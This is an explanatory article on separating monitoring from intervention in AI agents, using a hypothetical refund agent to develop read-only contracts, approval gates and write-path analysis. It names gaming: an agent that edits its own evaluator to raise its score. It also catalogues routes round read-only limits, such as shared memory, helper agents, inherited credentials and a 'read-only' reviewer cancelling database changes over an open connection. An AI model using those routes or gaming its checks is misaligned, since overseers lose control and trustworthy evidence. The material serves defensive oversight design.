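# Separating observation from intervention in AI agents: read-only monitors and gated, signed parameter changes

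## The two rules and where they come from

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking steps on its own. It reads a request, looks things up, calls other programs, and may then pay out money or change a record. Companies that run agents often use a second program to monitor them. The monitor can look for mistakes or fraud, and it can also find ways to improve the agent's work. Someone then has to decide whether the monitor may make those improvements itself.

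Some designers answer no, and build their systems on two rules:

1. A component that watches or deliberates may read another component's state but may not write to it.
2. A lasting change to the agent's parameters takes effect only through a gate that demands evidence and an authorised signature.

The *acting component* is the part of the agent that does the task. An *observer* is a component that reads the acting component's state in order to monitor or deliberate. *State* is whatever changes while the agent runs: variables, neural network activations, working memory, and the traces that record each step.

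*Parameters* are the lasting settings that shape future behaviour. Engineers mostly use the word for a network's weights, but standing instructions, numeric thresholds and learned rules also count because they outlast the current request. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), which describes a platform that improves deployed agents from records of their own work, lists four changeable parts of an agent: weights, the system prompt, tool definitions, and skills, which are procedures the agent can call on. Long-term memory is harder to classify, because a note that the agent keeps for only five minutes is state but works as a parameter if it is saved and reloaded every morning.

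A *proposal* is a suggested parameter change that has no lasting effect until it passes the *gate*, the mechanism that decides whether to adopt it. The gate must be outside the proposer's control. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that improve other agents, explains that an agent that can change its own evaluator can raise its score without improving the system. The limits on learning need the same protection. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the term "adaptation bounds" for the part of an agent's constraints that sets what learning may change and what requires explicit approval. In its scheme, the constraints themselves can change only with explicit approval.

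### The refund agent

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day. Its weights do not change, and its standing instructions set out the refund policy. It may pay up to 50 euros without asking anyone. It scores each request from 0 to 1 for how doubtful it looks, and requests that reach the escalation threshold of 0.7 go to a human employee. The weights, the instructions, the 50-euro limit and the threshold are parameters. Each request's score and the trace of how the agent arrived at it are state.

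Suppose that 300 requests a day score 0.7 or more, and another 400, all under the 50-euro limit, score between 0.6 and 0.7. An observer reads a week of traces. Many refunds in the second group look like ones the agent should not have paid, and the observer's analysis gives 0.6 as the right threshold.

If the observer can write the value itself, it makes the change at noon on Tuesday, and the staff then get 700 doubtful requests a day instead of 300. That may be an improvement, but unless something logged the edit, a manager who sees the longer queue on Wednesday cannot tell whether the customers or the agent changed. From Tuesday noon the traces also describe an agent that the observer has altered, so when the observer reads them to see whether 0.6 works, it is evaluating its own change. The observer may also have been wrong. If it mistook a run of complaints about late parcels for fraud,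 that mistake now affects how all 10,000 requests a day are handled, nobody else has reviewed it, and the observer could move the threshold to 0.5 by Friday for the same mistaken reason.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) attributes the danger of self-modification in conventional systems to this lack of a faithful record and of a way to undo changes. It proposes an architecture that logs every change to an agent's rules as an event, so that an engineer can replay a run as it was before the change. The paper argues from the design and does not build or measure a self-improving agent. At the retailer, the manager would know about Tuesday's edit, but the observer would still have decided on it alone, so the log would solve only part of the problem.

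If the observer can only propose changes, it files a request to lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 and attaches the traces that prompted it. The agent keeps using 0.7 while the gate checks the evidence and someone with the authority signs or refuses the change. Every adopted change therefore has a date, a proposer and an approver, and refused changes never affect customers. However, if the observer was right, the agent keeps paying bad refunds during the review.

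*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports a nearly identical episode from a demonstration, in which a program proposed lowering a notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 on the evidence of near misses. The change took effect after passing a fixed series of tests that the program could not modify. The tests determine mechanically whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, whatever the program claims, and reject any change whose effect on replayed cases differs from the predicted one. No person approved this change, because the design does not require human approval for changes that tighten the policy. A gate can therefore be automated, but a person should decide beforehand which changes it may pass without review.

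Other current designs use the same division:

- In *L3M*, a parent agent reads the logs of the agents below it, a model proposes edits to their personas, and a human reads the edits and publishes them.
- *EvoAgent* (2026) never lets an agent write a skill directly. The agent's skill tool offers ways to read and one action called "propose". In an earlier release, only the user interface enforced the user's confirmation of a new skill, which is a reminder that a rule can appear on the screen and be missing from the machinery underneath.
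- O'Reilly's *Human-in-the-Loop becomes an operational bottleneck* describes agents for insurance and finance whose only output that can change anything is a typed proposal. These proposals concern single actions, such as an insurance quote, so they are not parameter changes. But the agent's contract, which in one example includes an escalation threshold of 0.65, is a lasting setting, and the agent can neither read nor modify it. A human operator changes it by deploying a new version.

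Overseers, the people responsible for what an agent does, give three reasons for separating observation from intervention. The separation keeps the monitor from altering the evidence they rely on, lets them trace each change to whoever proposed it and whoever approved it, and limits the damage a faulty monitor can do.

### Monitoring and control in human memory

Both rules are older than language models and have more than one source. The terms "monitoring" and "control" come largely from psychology. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) models how people supervise their own learning. It splits thinking into an object-level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a working model of the object-level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, which uses control to modify the object-level below it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to the two ends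 of a telephone handset, one for listening and one for speaking.

Nelson and Narens's standard case is a student preparing for an exam. She judges how well she has learned an item (monitoring), compares that with the mastery she is aiming for, and either keeps studying or stops (control). Her judgement can be badly wrong. Nelson and Narens report an earlier experiment in which people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled only 49 per cent. Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation (Nelson and Narens also call for more work on motivation), but the result shows what can happen when people act directly on an unreliable judgement.

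The 1990 model fits the two rules well in one respect. It says control changes either the state of the object-level process or the process itself, which is close to the distinction between state and parameters. The first rule lets information reach the observer but prevents the observer from changing state, and the second requires changes to the process to pass through a gate. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for generative AI between self-control, which alters the output being produced, and self-adaptation, which carries over into later behaviour.

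In another respect the fit is poor, because Nelson and Narens do not propose that the monitor should lack control. In their model, the same meta-level must both monitor and control, because the model is meant to explain how people regulate themselves. They call monitoring "logically" independent of control, but they mean that a control action yields no information about its own result, so that information must come from elsewhere. The chapter's closest equivalent to a read-only observer is a briefly sketched "spylike mechanism", which has information about a system but no control over it. They give the example of a time traveller who may not affect history, and present the mechanism as a contrast to their own model.

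A design can follow the psychology faithfully and still break the first rule. *SOMA* (2026) cites the separation of monitoring and control in human metacognition as its pattern. A quick model reads the reasoning text of a slower one and estimates the probability that some described behaviour is occurring. A separate control layer then selects a response while the slower model is still thinking. An engineer can replace either layer without touching the other, but the supervisor as a whole still intervenes in the state of what it monitors. Under the two rules, the control layer would count as a write path, a route by which one component can change another, and the designer would have to declare it.

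Whether the change counts as *self*-modification also matters little for the rules, because the staff get 700 requests either way. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) makes that label depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Tuesday's edit is self-modification if the system includes both the retailer's agent and the observer, but an outside change if it includes only the agent.

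### Software that manages itself

Engineers faced the same problem in the early 2000s, when large computing systems were becoming too complex for people to tune by hand. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) described IBM's approach of attaching an "autonomic manager" to each managed element, such as a database or a server, and having it run a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. In *Distributed Control Loop Patterns* (2008), the manager monitors the resource through sensors to find symptoms, analyses them and requests a change, then plans the change and carries it out. Reading and writing have separate names in this tradition. IBM's lecture slides, *Autonomic Computing* (2004), distinguish the "sensor" and "effector" behaviour of the interface to a managed resource, though one manager normally has access to both.

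Cutting that loop between planning and executing leaves an observer that makes proposals. Kephart and Chess described such an arrangement as a temporary stage. Automated functions would first collect information for human administrators, then suggest courses of action, and finally, as the technology and people's faith in it improved, make and carry out lower-level decisions. They expected systems to tune their own parameters. The two rules deliberately stop at the advisory stage, at least for lasting changes, and let a proposal take effect only through the gate.

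Their vision does include an early form of rollback, the return to a previously approved set of parameters. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. Another component then reads the logs, infers which module caused the problem and sends a ticket to a developer. Because the tests run after installation, the same approach at the retailer would mean trying the 0.6 threshold on real customers and withdrawing it if the results looked bad.

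A German research programme called Organic Computing split the manager into an observer and a controller. Richter, Mnif and colleagues wanted systems of many parts to organise themselves without getting out of control (*Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*, 2006). *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures* (Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer, 2008) describes the resulting architecture. The observer measures the working system, summarises its observations as a list of situation parameters, and sends the list to the controller. Only the controller influences the working system.

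One test used a simulated road junction without traffic lights, where cars from two directions block each other in the middle. In one version, every car has its own observer and controller. The observer lists the neighbouring cars, how long each has waited, and which of them are in conflict with its own car. The controller compares waiting times and sends "stop" or "go". With this system, the cars no longer jammed. The observers never move a car, which illustrates the first rule, but the controller's stop signal changes only the car's state, not a lasting setting.

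*Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, 2015) adds two features that bear on lasting changes. The controller tests its plans in a sandbox before it reconfigures the working system, and the working system keeps running, with degraded performance, if the observer and controller both fail. Being able to run without the observer is a good start towards noninterference, which requires the system to behave the same whether or not the observer is running. However, the controller can change what the observer pays attention to, so influence runs both ways. Although Organic Computing separates observing from making changes, the same controller devises, approves and applies each change.

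### Certified procedures and divided duties

That last separation is an old bookkeeping practice. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned it into a model of computer security. They argued that businesses worry more about who may alter a record, and how, than about who may read a secret, which had been the focus of military security. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held that October in response to their paper, to lay the groundwork for a model of information integrity.

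Clark and Wilson's model marks some data as protected, such as an account balance. Users can change protected data only by running certified procedures, called well-formed transactions. Each procedure must take the data from one valid state to another, as double entry keeps a ledger in balance. The system stores a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Every procedure writes enough to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. A certified procedure must also check any input from outside and either convert it into protected data or reject it.

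The other half of the model is separation of duty. The clerk who orders goods should not also confirm their arrival and authorise the payment, since one dishonest person could then fake the whole purchase. Clark and Wilson apply the same principle to software by not allowing whoever certifies a procedure to run it.

The model applies almost directly to the refund agent. The threshold of 0.7 is protected data, and the observer's suggestion of 0.6 is outside input that has no authority by itself. The gate and the step that installs an approved value are certified procedures, and the observer may neither certify them nor sign its own proposal. The second rule descends most directly from this model. The model supports the first rule only partly, because it governs changes to protected data and barely covers programs that only observe, or the temporary state of what they observe.

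Designers of agents have begun to cite the Clark-Wilson model by name. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) credits Clark and Wilson for its rule that an item in an agent's memory gains more authority only when at least two independent parties corroborate it. The parties must use distinct authenticated channels or belong to different administrative domains, so that one attacker cannot pose as both.

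Clark and Wilson's scheme works only if the certified procedures are the only way to reach the protected data. In an accounting system, an administrator can more or less list the programs that touch the ledger. But an agent's behaviour also depends on text it reads, memory that other components fill, and training data that may include an observer's own reports.

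## Finding every route by which one component can change another

To apply either rule to the refund agent, the designer first lists everything about the agent that can change. The designer then looks for every write path to each item, including indirect ones, because a rule against writing doesn't block paths that nobody has identified.

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a method from computer security for this kind of search. Kemmerer designed it to find covert channels, which let one program leak information to another through things not usually treated as data, such as the lock on a file. He draws a table with a row for every attribute that several programs share and a column for every operation they can perform. Each cell records whether the operation reads the attribute, modifies it, or both. He then adds the indirect links. For example, if logging in reads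 the password file and updates a list of active users, an operation that reads the list might reveal something about the passwords, so he marks that operation as reading the password file too. He repeats this step until it adds no new marks.

The same table shows write paths if the observer takes the place of the leaking program. A path may exist wherever the observer can modify something that the acting component reads. Kemmerer's example system has an easily overlooked path of this kind. When a program opens a file for reading, the system adds it to the list of that file's current users, and no program can lock the file for writing until the list is empty. If the retailer kept its traces in such a file, an observer that opened it just to read could stop the agent from recording its next step.

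Kemmerer advises building the table from the written design and again from the code, because an English description cannot show every channel. Doing both increases confidence that the list is complete but does not guarantee it.

### What can change

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, sorts the changeable parts of a long-running agent into five layers:

1. Pretraining, which sets the model's original weights.
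2. Post-training alignment, which shapes its default behaviour and what it refuses to do.
3. Self-narrative, which covers role prompts and other files that describe the agent and its manner.
4. Memory, including the mechanism that decides what to keep.
5. Weight-level adaptation, meaning later changes to the weights, or to adapters (small add-on sets of weights), that grow out of the agent's own activity.

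The refund agent's standing instructions belong to the third layer, and any notes it keeps about customers belong to the fourth. Its weights do not change, so the fifth layer is inactive. The first two layers change only if the retailer switches to another model.

Tallam claims that the more consequential a change is, the harder it is to observe. Tallam rates the third layer's observability as high because anyone can compare two versions of a role prompt. Memory is rated medium because a reviewer can read a stored note without knowing how strongly it will sway the agent. Changes to weights are rated very low, and overseers can judge the first two layers only by how the model behaves.

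Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern by multiplying its rate of change, its influence on behaviour and one minus its reversibility, then dividing by its observability plus 0.05. For memory, the example values give 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.61. Self-narrative scores 0.02 and weight-level adaptation 0.90. But Tallam chose the input values to illustrate the scheme and made observability drop as influence grows, so the scores restate the claim and are not evidence for it.

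The claim is plausible for weights, since nobody can read an update to millions of numbers and predict what the agent will do next. It doesn't hold for the refund agent's escalation threshold, a single readable number that determines how many of 10,000 requests a day reach a person. The threshold, the tool definitions and the ordinary program code around the model don't fit well into any of the five layers, so the retailer's inventory needs an extra heading for them.

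"Observability" also conflates detecting a change with predicting its effects. An overseer can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, to detect a change to the weights as easily as a change to a prompt. Predicting the effects is harder for changes at lower levels, such as the weights.

The layers affect each other, which matters more for an inventory. In a small experiment, Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a cautious self-description, then replaced it with one that called for decisive answers and few caveats. Under the new description, the model built up memories of users who wanted speed. Tallam then restored the cautious description but left the memories in place. A second model rated the answers' decisiveness from 1 to 7. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68 per cent of the increase remained.

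Tallam interprets this as drift that outlasts the edit that caused it, but the experiment does not establish that the edit was the cause. The remembered users had asked for decisive answers, and no run let the cautious version collect memories from the same users, so the edited description may have had little to do with the change that remained. In a follow-up with two other models and 50 neutral memory items, answers also stayed far from the originals. Tallam accepts, however, that almost any change to the context might have done the same, and that the follow-up cannot separate such an effect from one carried by the memories. Still, the first and last runs of the original experiment had the same description and differed only in memory. An observer that can write to the refund agent's memory can therefore change the agent's behavior while its instructions stay locked.

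### How one component reaches another

Checking who has permission to edit each item misses indirect routes. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) separates permission, which covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a password file but Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. *Realized authority* extends this idea to agents. It is what a component can in fact bring about by any route, regardless of its label or settings.

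Suppose the retailer's observer has a setting that makes the trace database read-only. The table lists routes that an engineer might still find.

| Route | What the engineer finds at the retailer | What the observer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct write | The observer's account can still edit the settings file | The 0.7 threshold and the 50-euro limit |
| Shared memory | The observer and the agent keep notes in the same store | What the agent recalls about a customer |
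| Tools and shells | The observer has a command line on the agent's machine | The standing instructions |
| Delegated agents | The observer can start a helper that has editing rights | The standing instructions |
| Open connections and credentials | The observer inherits a logged-in session with the refund database | Refunds that the agent has entered but not completed |
| Messages | The observer's warnings appear in the text that the agent reads | The decision on the current request |
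| People who relay advice | A manager reads the observer's weekly report and edits the threshold | The 0.7 threshold |

The retailer wants to keep only the last route, provided the manager's edit goes through the gate. Training data that includes the observer's reports is another route.

Kemmerer's indirect step then has to be applied to the whole table. If a nightly job copies the most frequently used notes into the standing instructions, anyone who can write to the notes can also change the instructions, with a delay of one night. Checking the permissions on the instructions file alone would not reveal this route.

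Miller and Shapiro describe an analysis that looks only at permissions and assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. Its answer to whether one component can change another is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing how particular programs behave can then turn some of the maybes into noes, so the retailer's nightly job stays on the list until someone has read its code. The analysis leaves out covert channels such as Kemmerer's file lock, so an engineer needs Kemmerer's method as well.

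Credentials need particularly close scrutiny because programs usually run with far more authority than their tasks require. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the Unix command that copies a file. It needs access to only two files, but it receives just their names and has to open them itself, so it runs with the user's authority over every file the user can access. An observer that an engineer starts from her own account likewise runs with all of her authority.

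### What a read-only label is worth

The "tools and shells" row is the hardest to fill in, because the engineer often has only the tool's own description to rely on. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard through which agents find and call tools. The project explains in a post on tool labels (2026) that its read-only label is only a hint, and a server can attach it to a tool that deletes files. The project tells client developers not to rely on labels from untrusted servers, and to use network controls or sandboxes, which limit what a running program can reach, when they need firm guarantees.

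Labels can also be wrong without any dishonesty. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93 per cent. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather query returns the weather but also saves the city in a usage history, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An observer that used such a tool would leave a lasting record with every lookup, and if the acting component read that profile, the lookup would be a write path.

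The 9.93 per cent figure covers seven types of mismatch between a tool's description and its code, and only one type is undeclared changes to stored data. Most of the mismatches concern what a tool can do, typically because the description promises functions that the code lacks. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many supposedly harmless tools secretly write data. A language model also made the comparisons, with extra prompts to counter its tendency to agree with the question. The figure supports little more than reading a tool's code before trusting its description.

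Even an accurate label covers little. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) surveyed the standard labels on 98,291 tools and found them widespread but coarse. The labels give hints about a call as a whole, and cannot fully express whether its effect took place or how to undo it. Instructions to the agent are no better as a barrier, because a role prompt may steer an agent's behaviour but does not by itself create an enforceable limit (*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). So telling the observer that it is "an auditor who never edits" does not change any row of the retailer's table.

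### Measuring realized authority

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents' settings match what the agents can bring about. It covered three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, in 13 configurations.

Chen and colleagues began with a list of 599 outcomes in 46 categories, ranging from reading private files to changing passwords and deploying software. Each outcome specifies a target, the starting conditions and a test of completion, but not which tool to use. For each configuration, they read the source code and ran experiments in simulated environments to find out who could bring about each outcome. The possible participants, which they call principals, are the user, the main assistant, any agents it starts, and in some configurations a model that reviews requests.

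The central idea is the *minimal sufficient coalition*, a group of participants that can bring about an outcome but would fail if any member dropped out. Chen and colleagues use a bank as an example. If a case handler can pay compensation directly, the handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition. If the handler can only request the payment and a reviewer can only approve it, the coalition is both of them. If nobody can pay, there is no coalition.

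Three measures follow:

- *System Authority* is the share of the 599 outcomes that have at least one coalition.
- *Authority Separation* is the average size of the smallest coalition, taken over the outcomes that have one.
- *Principal Authority* is a score for one participant. For each outcome, the participant earns 1/*d*, where *d* is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes it, or 0 if none does. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes.

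In Codex's Ask mode, for example, where the user approves certain requests, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. It cannot bring about the remaining 2.

- System Authority: (318 + 279) ÷ 599 = 0.997
- Authority Separation: (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 = 1.467
- Principal Authority of the assistant: (318 × 1 + 279 × ½) ÷ 599 = 0.764
- Principal Authority of the user: (279 × ½) ÷ 599 = 0.233

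Each score measures what one participant could do, rather than its share of a total, so the scores need not add up to 1. If the assistant starts a second assistant with the same rights, both score 0.764. More agents can then act, but no outcome requires more agents to agree than before.

Gemini has an optional model reviewer, so each of its four modes counts as two configurations.

| Mode | Outcomes within reach | Authority Separation | Authority Separation with Gemini's reviewer |
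|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 1.467 | – |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 1.467 | – |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | – |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 1.000 | – |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 1.000 | – |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 1.857 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 1.692 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 1.092 | 1.947 |

The names of the modes are a poor guide to these numbers. "Full Access" adds only two outcomes to those Codex can bring about in Ask mode, but it lets Codex bring about all 599 without the user.

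OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool. A single participant can still bring about each of the 537 outcomes possible in Build mode, because the main agent keeps its shell, a command line that can run almost any other program. The main agent can also delegate work to agents that have the editing tool. Even Explore, an agent it can start to explore code, can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

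Gemini's reviewer, by contrast, removes no outcomes, but nearly all of them now require its participation. Only 11 finish before a request reaches it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a control changes authority only by removing routes to an outcome or by requiring more participants on the routes that remain. Blocking one tool does not change authority if another tool leads to the same result.

### The reviewer with a read-only profile

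Codex's Auto mode contains something close to an observer. A model called Guardian takes the user's place and approves or refuses requests. It has a read-only profile, but it can also run commands. Chen and colleagues found that Guardian can bring about 134 outcomes alone, and their appendix breaks the figure down:

| Kind of outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Reads of accessible resources | 104 |
| Read of login records | 1 |
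| Changes to a running shell, such as its variables and options | 18 |
| Changes to a terminal | 6 |
| Forcing a file's data onto the disk | 1 |
| Removing a segment of memory that programs share | 1 |
| Cancelling uncommitted changes in a database | 1 |
| Operations that depend on administrator rights already present | 2 |

The total is consistent with Guardian's published Principal Authority of 0.457, since (134 + 279 × ½) ÷ 599 gives the same figure. But 105 of the 134 outcomes are reads, which a read-only reviewer is supposed to be able to do. The other 29 are the finding that matters, though two of them required administrator rights that the test conditions supplied.

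In this profile, "read-only" restricts only the file system. It blocked ordinary file writes and forced deletions in the tests, but it did not cover the shell, the terminal or connections that were already open. The database test began with an open connection that had changes waiting for confirmation. Guardian cancelled those changes by sending a command over that connection, without writing to a protected file or opening a new connection. An observer at the retailer with such a connection could cancel refunds in progress even if every file on the machine were write-protected.

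### What the method cannot show

A missed route makes a system look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues point out that finding another route can only add to the reachable outcomes, so their System Authority figures are minimums and the number of participants they report as needed for an outcome is a maximum. Suppose the retailer overlooks the helper agent in its table and closes every other route by which the observer could edit the instructions alone. The retailer would conclude that an edit needs both the observer and a manager, but the observer could still make one through the helper without a manager. Principal Authority scores can be wrong in either direction, because a newly found route may raise one participant's score and show that another was never needed.

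The totals also count possible outcomes without weighting them by likelihood or harm. Reading a log counts as much as deploying software, so a fall from 552 outcomes to 76 does not mean that the danger has fallen by 86 per cent. A reviewer counts as a full participant even if it approves everything, and Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that people accept most permission prompts. Credentials already in place count as part of the environment, so no coalition includes whoever granted them. The results hold for particular versions of three products, whose source code Chen and colleagues consulted in August 2026.

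The measures should help the retailer most with the first five rows of its table. It can take "the threshold becomes 0.6" as an outcome and work out who can bring it about. As long as the observer's account can edit the settings file, the observer can do so alone, even if its access to the traces is read-only. Once the engineer has withdrawn that right and closed the other technical routes, the smallest coalition might be the manager alone, who can edit the file with or without advice. The observer's score for that outcome is then zero. But if the manager always follows the weekly report's recommendations, the observer still decides the threshold, and only the last row of the table records this influence.

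## Writing a read-only contract

The table of routes shows what the retailer's observer could change. A read-only contract lists what the observer may read and in what form, and allows only the write paths it names. To write one, the designer needs a definition of "no effect on the agent" that doesn't depend on particular tools or permissions, unlike the read-only profile of Codex's reviewer, which covered only files.

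Computer security has had such a definition since 1982, when Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference. One party is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other sees afterwards (Rushby, 1992, *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*). Earlier definitions mostly described mechanisms, such as rules on who may access what. Rushby objects that a system can easily follow such rules to the letter and still be obviously insecure. Noninterference specifies only the result, so engineers can use any mechanism that achieves it.

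### Noninterference as an equation

Goguen and Meseguer's version concerns a deterministic machine that several parties share. Take any sequence of actions, α, and delete from it every action by a party that must not interfere with the agent. Rushby calls the shortened sequence purge(α). Then let the agent perform one more action, *a*. The system is secure if, for every α and every *a*,

output of *a* after α = output of *a* after purge(α)

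At the retailer, α might consist of a customer filing a request, the observer opening the trace file, and the agent looking up the order. Purging α removes the observer's action. If the observer's reading locks the file, the agent's next attempt to record a step fails after α but succeeds after purge(α), so the equation does not hold.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can treat identical requests differently. For such an agent the equation has to compare probabilities:

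P(B | x, observer on) = P(B | x, observer off), for every x

Here B is the acting component's behaviour, and x is its inputs, starting state and starting parameters. If the agent pays 97 out of 100 45-euro requests of a certain kind with the observer off, it must pay the same proportion with the observer on.

How well the equation detects an observer's influence depends on the choice of x and B. The inputs in x must come from outside, like customers' messages and order records. If the designer also includes a note that the observer left in shared memory, both runs contain the note, and the comparison doesn't show the observer's influence. B can be too narrow. If it covers only the decision to pay or refuse, an observer that delays every refund by an hour passes. A designer who cares about delay has to include timing in B.

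The equation restricts only the observer's influence on the agent. The observer's reports may depend on the agent without limit. Military systems similarly let information flow freely from "confidential" up to "top secret" but not back down. The observer corresponds to the top-secret user, although the retailer is protecting the agent's behaviour rather than a secret.

Nobody can check every possible history. Rushby gives a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which replaces that task with three conditions on single steps:

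1. If two states of the system look alike to the agent, any action the agent takes returns the same output in both.
2. An action by the observer leaves the system looking the same to the agent.
3. If two states look alike to the agent, they still look alike after the same action has happened in both.

The third condition catches delayed effects, such as those of the nightly job that copies notes into the standing instructions. If the agent never opens the notes itself, it sees no change when the observer writes one, so the second condition holds. But two systems that differ only in those notes look the same to the agent at 11 p.m. and different after the job has run, so the third condition fails.

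The theorem applies to deterministic machines. A designer can extend it to a language model by treating the random seed as part of x, since behaviour that matches for every seed also matches in distribution. The theorem helps someone drafting a contract because it shows that conditions on single operations can guarantee a property of the whole system.

### Allowing one channel

The retailer does want the observer to have some influence eventually. If the gate adopts the observer's proposal of 0.6, the agent behaves differently from then on, and the plain equation no longer holds.

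Rushby's report mainly covers this kind of case, which he calls channel control. His standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Messages arrive on the "red" side and leave on the "black" side. Their contents must pass through an encryption unit, while their address headers go through a bypass because the network needs to read them. Red influences black, but may do so only through the encryption unit and the bypass.

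Goguen and Meseguer recognised that their first attempt to define this was wrong. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition, which is based on everything that happens after an action. Under it, an action on the red side may affect the black side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. At the retailer, Monday's report from the observer may affect Thursday's refunds only if the gate acts on the report in between.

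A causal diagram can express the same requirement, with an arrow from A to B wherever A can directly change B. The contract holds if every directed path from the observer's output to the agent runs through a named channel. The retailer's diagram should contain one such path, from the observer's proposal through the gate and the threshold to the agent's decisions. "Output" has to include every effect that running the observer has on the machine, including file locks and processor load.

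If the drawing is complete and contains no other path, the probability equation holds as long as the gate adopts nothing. The equation can also hold when other paths exist, because their effects can cancel out. For example, the observer's notes might make the agent stricter while its warnings make the agent more lenient by the same amount. The causal version is more demanding because it requires the engineer to close both paths even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

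Drawing the arrows correctly is difficult. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, calls the proper treatment of causal factors "very tricky" and argues that noninterference models must count programs among a system's inputs. For instance, if the observer can edit the nightly job's code, the drawing needs an arrow from the observer to that code as well as one to the notes.

Checking that the observer and the agent are isolated when the gate is off does not prove that the gate is the only channel. Rushby describes an early verification method of this kind, which later proved to be subtly flawed. Suppose, for example, that whenever the gate installs a new threshold, it also copies the observer's explanation into a change log that the agent reads. The check would pass because nothing gets through with the gate off, but once the gate is on, the observer can send the agent 300 words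 of its choice alongside each number. A contract therefore has to limit what may pass through a channel as well as name the channel.

### A contract for the refund agent

The retailer's contract might read as follows.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Reader | One account, which only the observer uses |
| Fields | Request number, amount, reason for the refund, doubt score, outcome, policy rule applied |
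| Schema | Numbers and fixed codes, with no free text |
| Source | A copy of the previous day's traces, made at 2 a.m. by a job that the observer cannot start or alter |
| Frequency | One read a day |
| Output | At most one proposal a week, containing the parameter's name, its present and proposed values, up to 50 request numbers and an explanation of up to 300 words |
| Destination | The gate's queue, and nowhere that the agent or its training data can draw on |
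| Named write path | If the gate adopts a proposal, it installs the new value and nothing else |
| Amendments | Through the gate, like any other lasting change |

Leaving out free text stops a customer from slipping the observer a message such as "recommend a higher threshold", but it also means the observer cannot check the agent's codes against the customer's own words. The observer in the earlier example mistook complaints about late parcels for fraud, and a code for "late delivery" helps it only if the agent recorded the right code. A retailer that worries more about misread complaints than about planted messages might reasonably include the text.

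A fixed schema also guards against accidents. If an engineer adds a trace field that happens to contain a login token for the refund database, the token does not reach the observer unless someone amends the contract.

Reading from a copy keeps the observer away from the agent's files and connections, and lets a reviewer open the exact data behind a proposal. But it delays detection. The observer cannot see a fraudulent refund paid just after midnight on Monday until 2 a.m. on Tuesday, after the agent has handled more than 10,000 further requests. A live feed would show the refund within seconds, but the designer would have to rule out locks, slowdowns and shared connections one by one.

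The observer receives the whole copy and never queries the agent's database, because a query is itself an output and may leave a record that the agent reads.

The output clause can set a precise limit on the information that passes from the observer to the agent. The explanation stops at the gate, so the agent receives only the adopted threshold. A threshold with two decimal places has 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. However, a limit on information does little to limit the effect. Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 takes very few bits but sends another 400 requests a day to the staff. The retailer could also limit the effect by setting a maximum step, such as 0.05 per proposal.

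### The Safe Interface Contract

The most detailed published contract of this type comes from research on artificial emotion. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025; published in *AI & Society* in 2026) examines whether a machine can use emotion-like signals to choose its actions without having the features that major theories associate with access consciousness. Roughly, a system has access consciousness if information inside it is available for flexible use throughout the system. Borotschnig does not aim to help overseers, and he does not claim that following his contract proves a system unconscious.

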